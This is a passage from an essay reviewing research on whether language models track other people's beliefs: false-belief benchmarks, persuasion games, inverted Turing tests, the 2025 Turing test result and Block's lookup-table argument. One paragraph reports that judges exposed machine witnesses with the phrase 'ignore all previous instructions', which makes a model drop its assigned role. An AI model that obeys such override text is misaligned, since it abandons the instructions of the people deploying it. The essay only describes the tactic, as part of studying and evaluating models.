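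When a third party exists only in words, nobody can see her, the narrator decides what she believes, and a reader can answer a conditional instead of thinking about her mind. Owen's presence fully solves the second problem, because his belief does not depend on the tester's account of it. It partly solves the first, because the machine can read his own messages instead of someone's summary and can ask him what he knows, although it still can't see him frown.

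The conditional shortcut is harder to rule out. The answer to "When would they be meeting if Nadia had not changed the plan?" is "ten" whether or not Owen is real. The shortcut fails only if Owen has misread a message, forgotten something or heard the news elsewhere. But real people often do these things without the tester having to arrange it.

### Conversations as reading material

In *FANTOM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) tested models on scripted conversations. They wanted to avoid the hints that stories contain, such as "Carlos did not see this", which people seldom give in conversation. An OpenAI model, davinci-003, wrote 256 conversations in which characters come and go. In one, Kailey leaves to get a coffee, and the others talk about Linda's golden retriever before she comes back.

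The machine reads the conversation and must identify what breed Kailey would think the dog is, who could answer a question about the breed, and who knows that the dog is a golden retriever. Depending on the question, the answer is free-form, a list of names, multiple choice, or yes or no. All the answers depend on who heard what, so a machine that has worked this out should get them all right.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about 90 out of 100 on the yes-or-no questions about who had a piece of information. Even when told to reason step by step, it answered only 26.6 per cent of the sets without a mistake, and this fell to 14.8 per cent when the researchers tested the same version again in October. Graduate students in computer science answered 28 of 32 sets (87.5 per cent) without a mistake, but their sets had fewer questions because Kim and colleagues left out the yes-or-no versions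 as redundant. Training a smaller model on similar conversations raised its score to 53.7 per cent. As with Kosinski's tasks, all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the effect of scattered errors.

When the models listed the characters who knew something, they more often included someone who had missed it than left out someone who had heard it. A model in this test has read the whole conversation, and it tends to attribute what it has read to Kailey. In Owen's chat, the same error would be to treat him as knowing about nine o'clock.

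FANTOM still differs from Owen's chat in important ways. Kailey doesn't know the dog's breed, but she has no false belief about it, so a reader can do well by listing who was present at each moment. This is easy because Kailey announces when she leaves and when she returns. She also can't contradict the machine, because her part in the conversation ends before the test begins. The models tested are from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

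### When the user is the one who is mistaken

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) found that language models were worse at answering questions about a user's false beliefs than about other people's, even though the user stated the beliefs outright. A question about the user would be "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" The right answer is yes, even though the capital is Canberra. The 15 models in the study were right 54.4 per cent of the time when the false belief was the user's and 80.7 per cent of the time when it was someone else's.

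*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, the later version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent when the user's belief was true to 64.4 per cent when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

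These results are odd because the questions need hardly any inference. The user has just stated the belief, so a program that copied phrases would answer them all correctly. A likely explanation is that developers train models to correct users' mistakes, so the models correct a false statement whatever the question was. This would also explain why the models did better with third persons such as Mary, since there is less reason to correct someone who is not there to read the correction.

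If this explanation is right, a low score does not show that a model cannot ascribe false beliefs to the user. Someone who replies "No, it's Canberra" may well have understood that the user thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney, since that is the usual reason for correcting him. The user could check by asking, "If nobody had corrected me, what would I have written in a geography quiz?" A model that answered "Sydney" would have taken account of his belief, while one that answered "Canberra" would have a more serious problem, since it would have failed to do so even when the question depended on it.

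The difference is still a reason not to judge how a machine treats its users by how it treats characters in stories. Children did about equally well with dolls, pictures and real people, but these models did much worse when the mistaken person was "I" than when the person was named.

However, the researchers produced these first-person questions from templates, and nobody sending them held the belief or could be surprised by the reply. The questions look as though they come from a real user, but the tester gets none of the advantages of having one.

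### A partner who has to be persuaded

Psychologists have long used persuasion to study children's understanding of other people, because a good argument has to suit what the listener believes and wants. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method into a typed game for adults and language models, called MindGames. The paper defines "planning theory of mind" as the ability to work out how to change someone's mental states so that they act in a certain way.

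In each game, a persuader and a target discuss three proposals, such as three policies on AI. Each proposal affects three things, for instance safety, the speed of development and public trust, so there are nine facts to know. The persuader knows them all and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target lacks four of them. The researchers arranged the facts and the target's preferences so that:

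- knowing only what it knows at the start, the target prefers another proposal, say C;
- if it learns two particular facts, it prefers A;
- if it learns everything, it prefers B.

The persuader therefore cannot win by telling the target everything, or by talking only about the merits of A. In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, while in the "hidden" version the persuader has to ask.

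The target was a program. It truthfully answered the persuader's questions about its information and preferences but volunteered nothing. It always chose the proposal that best fit its preferences, given the information it had, so charm and rhetoric had no effect.

A persuader could occasionally win by luck. Of the nine facts, two are needed, either of another two would spoil the result, and five make no difference. If a persuader picks a fact at random n times, perhaps repeating some, the chance of winning is

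P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The part in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts then turn up among the other seven. The result is highest when n is 6, at about 7.5 per cent. Moore and colleagues used 10 per cent as a more generous estimate of chance.

People won 29 per cent of the hidden games, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The model did not do significantly better than chance. In the revealed games, o1-preview won 78 per cent and people won 22 per cent. The model could evidently work out which facts to disclose when it was shown the target's knowledge and preferences. People apparently found this hard, and seeing the information did not help them.

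The transcripts suggest why o1-preview did badly in the hidden games. It gave away 2.3 facts on average in its first turn, while people gave away 0.5 and asked more questions. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40 per cent of games, and none of the models did so in more than 23 per cent.

Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a planning theory of mind and that the models lack one, but their own variations on the hidden game suggest a narrower conclusion. After seeing an example of a successful game, o1-preview won 60 per cent of the time. It won 80 per cent when the researchers made it choose on each turn between disclosing a fact and asking a question. Each variation had only 20 games, but o1-preview seems to have been able to use the answers once something led it to ask. It also asked more often when the researchers removed all words for mental states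 and described the target as an automated system. It may be more likely to question a system than a person, though 20 games are too few to be confident of that.

### Persuading people instead of a program

The target had been a program, so it was unclear what would happen with a person. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, and three kinds of target. The first was the same program. The second was people who really lacked some of the facts but pretended to have preferences the researchers gave them. The third was people with their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

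| Target | Hidden: o3 | Hidden: people | Revealed: o3 | Revealed: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 showed the same pattern as its predecessor. But in the hidden games with assigned preferences, it persuaded about half of the people, though it asked them an average of only 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted. It did at least as well as the human persuaders, but neither of its leads in the hidden games with people was statistically significant. Some of the groups were very small, and the 94 per cent figure comes from only 18 games.

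To find out how o3 had done this, the researchers worked out what the program would have chosen if given the same facts as the people with assigned preferences. In the hidden games, o3 would have persuaded it only 2 per cent of the time, so o3 had seldom won by finding the two facts that the target needed. People were easier to persuade than the program because they volunteered information and could change their minds about what mattered. In one conversation, o3 tried to recast the target's concern for safety by arguing that tight controls often hide problems. When two proposals seemed equally good, people may also have chosen the one that the persuader wanted, whereas the program stuck to its first choice.

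In these games, the human persuaders would also have persuaded the program only 2 per cent of the time, although they had done much better when they actually faced it. They seem to have stopped finding out what the target knew and wanted once they no longer needed to. A live participant can therefore make a test worse. If the tester counts only whether the person was persuaded, a machine can pass by being agreeable or wordy.

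A real person's beliefs and desires are also harder to know than Sally's, which the tester makes up. In the third experiment, the researchers had to exclude 224 of the 422 games because the target's first choice did not match the preferences they had inferred from the survey.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have failed against the program for reasons other than a poor grasp of minds, such as difficulty planning several steps ahead or dealing with such an unhelpful partner. The model was also released in April 2025, so we can't infer from its score how the best models of late 2026 would do.

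### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In the revealed games, o3 used information about its partner well, but in the hidden games it often failed to seek that information. A machine might also have the information and not act on it. For example, if a partner in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, a machine may correctly predict that she will play rock again, but then play scissors and lose.

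Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish "literal theory of mind", the ability to predict what others will do, from "functional theory of mind", the ability to adapt to a partner by responding rationally to what she does. Many of the open-source models they tested predicted well but struggled to adapt, even to partners who behaved in very simple ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a gap between knowing and doing. Riemer and colleagues argue that most tests of theory of mind for language models are "broken" because they measure only literal theory of mind.

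The gap may be smaller in newer models, since GPT-5 matched or beat people in the games described earlier. But the argument for testing the two abilities separately doesn't depend on current models being bad at either.

This is easier to do with a machine than with a person, because the tester can copy the conversation. When Owen comes back and asks about the gym, she makes two copies. In one, she asks the machine what time Owen thinks the meeting is. In the other, she lets it reply to Owen. If it says "ten" in the first copy but tells Owen in the second that he has time for the gym, it has predicted his belief without acting on it. Asking both questions in the same conversation would spoil the test, because asking what Owen thinks strongly hints that he is mistaken.

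### Adapting without ascribing

One could object that a machine can learn to adapt to people without ascribing mental states to them. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, already adapted to people in a crude way. As Bonard explains, it looked for words such as "mother" and replied with something like "Tell me more about your family." It also repeated people's sentences back to them, changing "my" to "your". Its replies suited the person it was talking to, but it could not represent what that person believed.

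A language model can learn far subtler habits than ELIZA's. In the chats it learns from, people who come back after an absence often get a summary of what they missed. A machine with this habit would tell Owen about the new time without considering what he believed. The tester can check for such a habit by varying the chat.

| What the tester changes | A machine that tracks what Owen knows | A machine that always tells people what they missed |
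|---|---|---|
| While Owen is away, Nadia says that he has just texted to agree to nine o'clock | does not present the change as news | tells him about the change |
| Owen never leaves, but his message shows that he has misread "nine" as "noon" | corrects him | says nothing, because he was not away |
| While Owen is away, Nadia plans a surprise party for him | keeps it from him | spoils the surprise |

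The surprise party is the most demanding of these because the machine has to preserve Owen's ignorance instead of correcting it. Wimmer and Perner did something similar when they asked children where Maxi would send a rival and where he would send a friend. A habit of giving helpful summaries isn't enough here, because the machine also has to recognize when to keep quiet. If Owen asks whether he should keep Saturday evening free, the machine has to judge what he would conclude from each possible reply before it sends one.

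A printed schedule on Nadia's fridge that still lists the meeting at ten could be the counterpart here to the outdated photograph. Suppose that after Owen comes back, Nadia mentions that she has set her alarm for seven because the new time is an hour earlier. Owen can then work out that the meeting is at nine, so a machine that keeps track of his beliefs should no longer need to tell him, even though the schedule is still wrong.

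In a persuasion game, the tester could decide at random which facts the partner knows, keep everything else the same, and see whether the machine's messages change. Counting the messages or facts is not enough to detect a change. In the third experiment, o3 disclosed about five facts per game whether or not it could see what the target knew, but it persuaded more people when it could, so it may have chosen its facts differently.

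A determined sceptic could propose a new habit to explain each of these cases, but these habits would come ever closer to a record of what Owen believes, like the patches to the rule about Sally's absence. Moore and colleagues distinguish learning which cues go with which behaviour from understanding that beliefs and desires cause behaviour, so that one can change what people do by changing what they believe. The variations on Owen's chat would be good evidence of this understanding but not proof, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as Moore and colleagues say of their own results.

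### Simulated partners

It takes time and money to recruit people like Owen, so researchers often have programs play their parts. In *ToMATO*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) had two copies of a language model play characters in a conversation. They prompted each copy to write down a thought before each message, hidden from the other copy and beginning with words such as "I feel" or "I think that she feels". They then used these thoughts as the right answers to multiple-choice questions about the characters. If Alice writes that she feels frustrated, and Bob writes that he thinks she feels relieved, then Bob has a false belief about Alice.

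The method produced 5,400 questions from 753 conversations. When asked about one character's false beliefs about what another believed, people chose the intended answer 84 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini 60 per cent. Shinoda and colleagues used models because real conversations are expensive to collect and raise privacy problems, and because people do not always report their own mental states accurately.

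But Alice is again a hypothetical third party. "Alice feels frustrated" is the right answer only because a program wrote that sentence when prompted to continue "I feel". The program's output settles what Alice feels, as a narrator's statement would in a story. When 16 per cent of people's answers differ from the intended ones, the researchers cannot ask Alice who is right. Appealing to mental states that the language model playing Alice may have would assume an answer to the question of whether machines have beliefs.

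Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, also used simulated characters, but asked what a character would do. In one scenario, a speaker asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If only the listener knows this, the question is a request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open. If both know it and each knows that the other does, the speaker probably wants to find out whether the window can be opened anyway. Lombardi and Lenci ran 200 simulations with GPT-4o mini and report that it often failed to choose actions that fitted the characters' beliefs. This is a better test of acting on beliefs than asking where Sally will look. But the researchers wrote each character's beliefs into its memory, so the test is still about people who exist only as descriptions.

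The program in MindGames falls somewhere between these characters and Owen. The researchers decided what it knew and wanted, but in the hidden games they did not tell the persuader. The persuader had to ask, and the program's final choice could show that the persuader had misjudged it. A simulated partner can therefore test whether a machine finds out what it needs to know about someone and uses that information. But the results may not carry over to people. In the hidden games, o3 persuaded the program 6 per cent of the time and people with assigned preferences 51 per cent of the time.

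## The judge's own tendency to see minds

In the persuasion games, the same model did well or badly depending on who was reading its messages. The verdict in a Turing test also depends partly on what the machine types and partly on how readily the judge sees minds in things.

Watt explained this with an example from the philosopher John Haugeland. If someone hands you an object and claims that it plays chess, you can check only by treating what it does as chess moves and seeing whether they are legal and sensible. The result therefore depends on your interpretation as well as on the object. Watt wondered whether intelligence might likewise be a joint property of the system, the observer and the way they interact. His examples don't require that conclusion. Temperature is a property of the room even when a bad thermometer misreads it. Human judges can be wrong in systematic ways, and that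 is a problem for a conversational test even if intelligence is a property of the system alone.

### A counsellor who answered at random

In 1967, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel described a case in which students put questions to what they took to be a human counsellor, who could answer only "yes" or "no". The answers were random, but Watt recounts that the students soon found meaning in them. When an answer contradicted an earlier one, they adjusted their idea of the advice until both fitted. A student who was told that he should leave home, and then that he should stay, might decide that the counsellor was taking account of something he had said in between.

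Watt pointed out that the students had no reason to suspect such a system and were not judging it critically. They believed a person was answering, so it was sensible to look for a person's meaning in an odd reply. Readers of Austen also start by assuming that somebody meant what they are reading. The experiment shows that this assumption can sustain a conversation even when the answers contain no information about anybody's thoughts.

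Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA built its replies from the user's own words. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. People now call the habit of crediting simple programs with human qualities the ELIZA effect. The anecdote is weaker evidence of this habit than it sounds, because someone may want privacy to write a diary without thinking that the diary understands her.

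In a study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT. About two-thirds allowed at least some possibility that it had conscious experiences, though a person could do so while thinking it very unlikely. Those who used ChatGPT more often tended to rate the possibility higher. Everyone in the survey knew that ChatGPT was a program, so people can evidently ascribe mental states to something they call a machine. We therefore cannot tell from a verdict of "machine" in a Turing test whether the judge thinks it has a mind.

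### A typist taken for a program

Judges also make the opposite mistake, by taking a person for a machine. In 1985 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described how a group of people had tricked him by posing as an artificial intelligence over a teletype link. He saw through it after about an hour. In an earlier trial without Hofstadter, a student had played the program for a class. He answered as himself, without trying to sound mechanical, yet nobody seems to have suspected that a person was typing. Their teacher concluded that the class would accept anything on a screen as the work of a machine, "no matter how sophisticated, insightful, or poetic".

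Judges in ordinary Turing tests also mistake real people for machines. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) cites a test in which each judge talked to one hidden partner at a time. The judges took the best version of GPT-4 for a person in 54 per cent of its games, but recognised real people as people in only 67 per cent of theirs.

Hofstadter thought the medium through which we talk to someone affects only how quickly we can draw conclusions about them. Watt disagreed. Turing had put the players behind a teletype so that their bodies would not influence the judge, but Watt argued that this replaces one set of cues with another. In the 1990s, people expected to find a dumb machine at the other end of a terminal, so a typed reply started at a disadvantage. He suggested that a telephone might produce different verdicts, because people associate telephones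 with people.

In the test described later in this section, researchers made the screen look like an ordinary messaging application. Most people use these applications to write to friends, so the same typed words may now suggest a person where they once suggested a computer. This could change again as people spend more time typing to chatbots.

Judges would still be biased if they could see the machine's body. Watt cites experiments by Eddy and colleagues in which people, without any real interaction, ascribed mental states to animals roughly according to how similar the animals seemed to humans. He also thought that learning how a program works makes people less willing to ascribe a mind to it, even if its behaviour has not changed.

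Dennett wanted judges to assume that a machine does not think until it proves otherwise. Watt replied that, at least in some circumstances, people often start from the opposite assumption in everyday psychology. Neither starting point is safe in general, since a sceptical judge would have done better than Garfinkel's students, but the class that misjudged the typist did so because it was sceptical.

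### The machine as judge

Watt responded by testing the judge's tendency to see minds. In his inverted Turing test, the machine is the judge and has to decide which of its hidden partners are human. The experimenters already know which partners are human and how human judges do with the same kinds of partner. The table shows what the machine has to do.

| Hidden partners | What human judges do | What the machine must do to pass |
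|---|---|---|
| Two people | cannot pick out one as the human | fail to tell them apart |
| A person and a machine that passes the normal Turing test | cannot tell them apart | fail to tell them apart |
| A person and a machine that fails the normal Turing test | tell them apart | tell them apart |

The second row follows the wording of Watt's article. His thesis has "a machine of the same class as itself" instead, but in both versions the machine's ability to tell machines from people should match a person's. A perfect detector of machines would therefore fail. To pass, a machine has to be fooled when people are, because Watt wanted to know whether it ascribes minds as people do, and people do so imperfectly.

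Watt also had a rule against unfair knowledge. A machine that meets a copy of itself may recognise it by something unrelated to understanding minds. He compared this to making one identical twin the judge and the other a player, and letting the judge ask what colour the player's eyes are.

Watt's inverted test partly avoids his earlier problem with puppets, because the machine must decide whether to ascribe minds to partners who are actually there and can answer its questions. He claimed the test had an advantage over Turing's "in practice if not in principle", because it lets us assess how the machine ascribes mental states to third parties.

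However, "this one is human" is a very general ascription. A machine could get it right without working out anything the partner believed, wanted or had misunderstood. To test whether the machine can work those things out, a tester would have to ask it more specific questions and check the answers with the partner, as with Owen and his missed message.

Watt valued the inverted test for being two-sided, since only humans judge in Turing's original. Strictly, though, the inverted test only swaps the roles, making the machine the judge. In a fully reciprocal version, people and machines would take turns in both roles, and each participant would get one score as a judge and another as a player. Comparing the scores could show that a machine was good at passing for a person but poor at judging whether others were people.

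A similar name sometimes refers to a different game. In the "reverse Turing test" described in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), a machine also asks the questions, but the person passes by being mistaken for a machine. This mainly tests the person's idea of how machines talk.

### Three objections

*Psycoloquy* published several replies to Watt. In one, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that the inverted test is redundant because the standard test can already check the same ability. The judge could, for example, paste two conversations into the chat and ask the machine which of them came from a person. If the machine judged differently from people, its answer would reveal that it was a machine.

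In his thesis, Watt conceded that a critical judge with unlimited time should be able to detect naive psychology in the standard test, but he doubted that people could stay critical for long enough, given how readily they ascribe mental states to almost anything. This is a reasonable practical concern, since the standard test depends on a judge who may be as generous as Garfinkel's students. The inverted test instead produces a list of verdicts that experimenters can score.

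French raised a more serious difficulty, which he summarised in his 2000 history of the Turing test. He argued that a mindless program could pass the inverted test without ascribing mental states to either partner. It could ask both partners his subcognitive questions, like the one about "Flugly", and pick the one whose answers were closer to the poll results.

Watt's thesis addresses the general worry that a machine might merely simulate the right behaviour. A machine can easily simulate an inability to tell two partners apart, he says, by guessing. But he thought that simulating a person's ability to tell them apart would take all the background knowledge needed to pass the standard test. French's program avoids this requirement by using the knowledge of the people in the poll. Later work on detecting machine-written text also suggests that less knowledge is needed than Watt supposed. Rathi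 and colleagues cite a study in which the best detector, a language model with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, identified GPT-4's writing with 90 per cent accuracy.

Watt has a better defence in the second row of the table. Machines often fool lay judges but would not fool a statistical detector, so the detector would be too accurate to pass the inverted test. French's program might fail for the same reason. But this only makes the programmer's job harder. A program trained on thousands of human verdicts could learn to copy people's mistakes as well as their successes, perhaps from features such as spelling and message length. Passing the test would show that a machine reaches the same verdicts as people, but not how it reaches them.

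The sociologist Harry Collins (1997), in *The editing test for the deep problem of AI*, proposed a different test, in which a machine edits short passages of faulty text. People constantly repair each other's mistakes when they talk, but computers did not repair people's mistakes. Collins called this "interpretative asymmetry". He thought that a machine able to make such repairs must have learned from its social surroundings as people do, and that the editing test would be enough to show whether it had. The asymmetry may also explain part of the ELIZA effect, since users supply the sense missing from a program's replies.

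An editor given the note "I eight Mark's sandwich, don't tell him" has to see that the writer meant "ate". Language models now make corrections like this easily, though they have learned mostly from text rather than by growing up among people. So either learning from text is closer to Collins's social learning than he expected, or short passages are a weaker test than he thought. Watt believed his inverted test would also test the skill of repair, but it does so less directly, because a judge may just count a partner's mistakes as signs of a machine or of a person.

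### GPT-4 judges people and itself

Nearly thirty years after Watt's proposal, Rathi and colleagues ran a version of it using 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test, in which people had questioned hidden partners called witnesses. Half of the witnesses were people. The others were ELIZA and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each with its own instructions about how to behave. The researchers gave the transcripts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked them to judge whether each witness was human, with a level of confidence and a reason.

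The original judges were right 64.8 per cent of the time, GPT-4 36.4 per cent and GPT-3.5 31.4 per cent. Guessing at random would have given about 50 per cent. Both models recognised ELIZA as a machine every time, but GPT-4 judged real people to be human in only 34.8 per cent of cases and the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 70.9 per cent.

A score so far below chance is more informative than one near it. Reversing all of GPT-4's verdicts would have made them right 63.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as those of the people who had asked the questions. The model was therefore sensitive to some difference between people and programs, but mostly swapped the labels. By Watt's standard, it did well on the third row of the table and failed the second, where it should have been unable to tell the two apart.

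Rathi and colleagues suggest that the models learn what human writing looks like from their training data, which their own output imitates, and may not learn it in enough detail to tell the imitation from the original. Watt's rule about identity is also relevant, because GPT-4 was judging witnesses based on GPT-4 and may have treated text like its own as normal.

The experiment differed from Watt's proposal in that the models read other people's conversations and could not ask questions. To see how much this mattered, the researchers had 109 psychology students read fifty of the same transcripts each. The students were right 48.6 per cent of the time. They judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 78 per cent of cases and real people in 58.2 per cent, so they too took the program for a person more often than they did actual people. Some of the gap between the students and the original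 judges may be due to differences between the two groups, since the original judges had come through social media. But the students recognised people and ELIZA about as well as the original judges had, and did worse only with the language models, which suggests that being unable to ask questions made the language models harder to detect.

GPT-4's overall accuracy was not significantly lower than that of these readers. But it agreed with them on only 56 per cent of transcripts, not much more than two unrelated judges would, and it called real people human far less often than they did. When the researchers showed GPT-4 fifty transcripts in a row instead of one at a time, its accuracy rose to 58 per cent, although they didn't tell it which verdicts were correct. The sample is small, but a judge who can compare several witnesses may be less inclined to rely on a fixed idea of what people sound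 like.

Later studies have tested newer models than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. *Human or Machine?* (2026) had nine models judge spoken dialogues, so it is only a rough guide to typed ones. The models averaged 45 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for human judges, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63 per cent. Several models called almost everything human, while another leaned heavily towards "machine", so machine judges, like people, can be biased in either direction.

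*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) returns to typed conversation, with 557 pairs of dialogues. In each pair, the same judge questioned a person and a machine, and the model under test has to say which is which. This improves on single transcripts because a model that tends to call everything human gains no advantage from doing so. But the model still only reads finished dialogues. Watt's judge would have chosen the questions, which matters because good judges differ from bad ones largely in what they ask.

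### A shy nineteen-year-old beats real people

The dialogues in those pairs come from the best-known recent Turing test, which Jones and Bergen (2025) report in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They ran it with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. A judge typed to two witnesses at once on a split screen, one a person and the other a machine, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. Both witnesses were trying to seem human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

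The language models received one of two sets of instructions. The shorter set contained an instruction to convince the judge that the model was human, and background such as the rules and recent news. The longer set added the persona of a rather introverted nineteen-year-old interested in video games and internet culture. This character doesn't try very hard to seem human, knows no more than most people, leaves out full stops and usually replies in fewer than five words.

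| Machine witness | How often the judge picked it as the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would win about half its games. GPT-4.5 with the persona did significantly better than that in both groups. In this form of the test, a judge who picks the machine as the human also takes a real person for a machine, and this happened in nearly three-quarters of those games. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges were not just guessing.

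The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, perhaps partly by lowering what judges expected. Judges can excuse a shy teenager who types three words and doesn't know the answer. In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia, so judges could attribute its strange replies to illness. Weizenbaum mocked the idea by claiming he could simulate an autistic infant with an electric typewriter that just hummed, whatever anyone typed. The joke is unkind, but it illustrates how little a program has to do to satisfy a judge with very low expectations.

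Jones and Bergen recorded what the judges asked and how they explained their verdicts. Judges made small talk about things like jobs and daily activities in 61 per cent of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Only 12 per cent of games included questions of knowledge or reasoning like Turing's sums and chess problems. The judges' reasons most often concerned the witness's writing style (27 per cent) or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent), and many judges said they just had a feeling.

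Questions about human experiences were among the least useful for identifying the person, though they seem like a natural way to look for a mind. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions", which can make a language model drop its role. They also tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. These tactics work by exposing how the program was made, and they reveal little about what the witness believes or feels.

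Some of the judges who picked ELIZA as the human did so because it seemed sarcastic or rude, and they thought an AI would be more polite. This is an odd version of the ELIZA effect, because the program did not charm them into seeing a mind in it. They concluded that it must be a person because it was unlike the helpful chatbots they knew. People in the 1960s could not have made that mistake from the same replies, because they had no such chatbots to compare it with.

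In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that fooling many people some of the time does not show that a machine could fool a trained judge. The data are partial evidence against this objection, since judges who knew about language models or often used chatbots were not consistently more accurate. But knowing about language models is different from having practice in exposing them, and Jones and Bergen agree that expert judges, longer conversations or a reward for correct verdicts might change the result. The students, who could ask about life on their own campus, did somewhat better than the people recruited online.

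A Finnish experiment gives more reason to doubt that local knowledge helps a judge recognise a machine. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested whether it is harder for a language model to pass as human in Finnish, among Finns. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Judges also gave their opinion at several points during each game, and 24 per cent of these opinions were undecided, compared with 8 per cent of the final verdicts. Both right and wrong answers became more common by the end, so the extra conversation seems to have made judges more willing to decide but not much more accurate. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out that Finnish judges do a little better than chance.

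### What a verdict of "human" is worth

The figures from the two-party test that Rathi and colleagues cite give a rough idea of how much one verdict should change our minds. Suppose a hidden partner is equally likely to be a person or the best version of GPT-4. Judges said "human" for 67 per cent of people and 54 per cent of GPT-4's games. If a judge says "human", the probability that the partner is a person is then

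0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.54) ≈ 0.55

The verdict raises the probability that the witness is human from 50 per cent to 55. For the students who only read transcripts, the same calculation gives 0.582 ÷ (0.582 + 0.78), or about 43 per cent, so their verdict of "human" made it slightly more likely that the witness was GPT-4. A judge who is fooled this often tells us very little about whether the witness is a human or a machine, let alone whether it has mental states.

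The persona makes it even harder to infer mental states from the judges' choices. Telling GPT-4.5 to be shy and leave out full stops doubled the number of judges who chose it, but is unlikely to have doubled its understanding of other people. Most of the increase must come from a better match with what the judges expected a person to sound like. Likewise, GPT-4.5 lost most of its games without the persona, but this was no sign that it was bad at ascribing beliefs.

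Jones and Bergen make a fair case that tricks don't explain the whole result. The machine has to seem more human than a particular real person answering the same judge, and they argue that bad style alone can lose a game but good style alone cannot win one. A machine that ignored what the judge had just said, or took a joke as an insult, would probably lose to a person who didn't. The wins are therefore some evidence that GPT-4.5 can respond to people appropriately in five minutes of small talk, which takes at least the appearance of naive psychology. They are weaker evidence than a correct answer to the question about Sally with its controls, because nobody designed the conversation to make a machine without that ability fail.

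The verdict on whether a machine has mental states of its own depends mostly on the judge. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, observes that some people infer from the results of such tests that language models think, others accept that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and others deny that they have passed at all. All three groups can accept the same win rates but disagree about what follows from them, so more verdicts of "human" would not settle the dispute.

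To study the first question, a tester could ask each judge to note privately, at a few points in the conversation, what he believes and what he has misunderstood, instead of deciding who is human. Afterwards the tester would ask both witnesses what the judge had believed at those points. The human witness's answers would show how well a person can do with the same messages, and the judge's readiness to see minds would no longer affect the score.

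## From right answers to a mind that believes

Suppose a machine correctly says where Sally will look, changes its answer when Anne telephones her, tells Owen about the new meeting time and keeps quiet about his surprise party. A tester would have good evidence that the machine can ascribe beliefs to others, but not that it has beliefs of its own. Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass all these tests and, he thought, have no intelligence at all.

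### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagined programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks are always sensible, and store the list in a machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. To keep the answers consistent, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

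This machine would pass every test of ascription that fits into an hour of typed conversation. It would answer correctly about Sally, the telephone call and any other change a tester thought of, because the programmers would have anticipated it. But it only matches what the tester has typed against a list, without working anything out about Sally.

Block concluded that a machine that picks its replies from a ready-made list has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the cleverness belongs to whichever programmer thought of the pun. He compared the machine to a man named Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves and playing them against the other. Jones read about the trick in a comic book. We would take him for a genius until we learned his method. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on what produces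 it, a view that Block calls psychologism. He accepted that Martians might process information very differently from us and still be intelligent, but he did not think a list of ready-made replies was enough.

### How large the table would be

Block estimated the size of his list himself. He started from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposed, arbitrarily by his own account, that 10^15 of these make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

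(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

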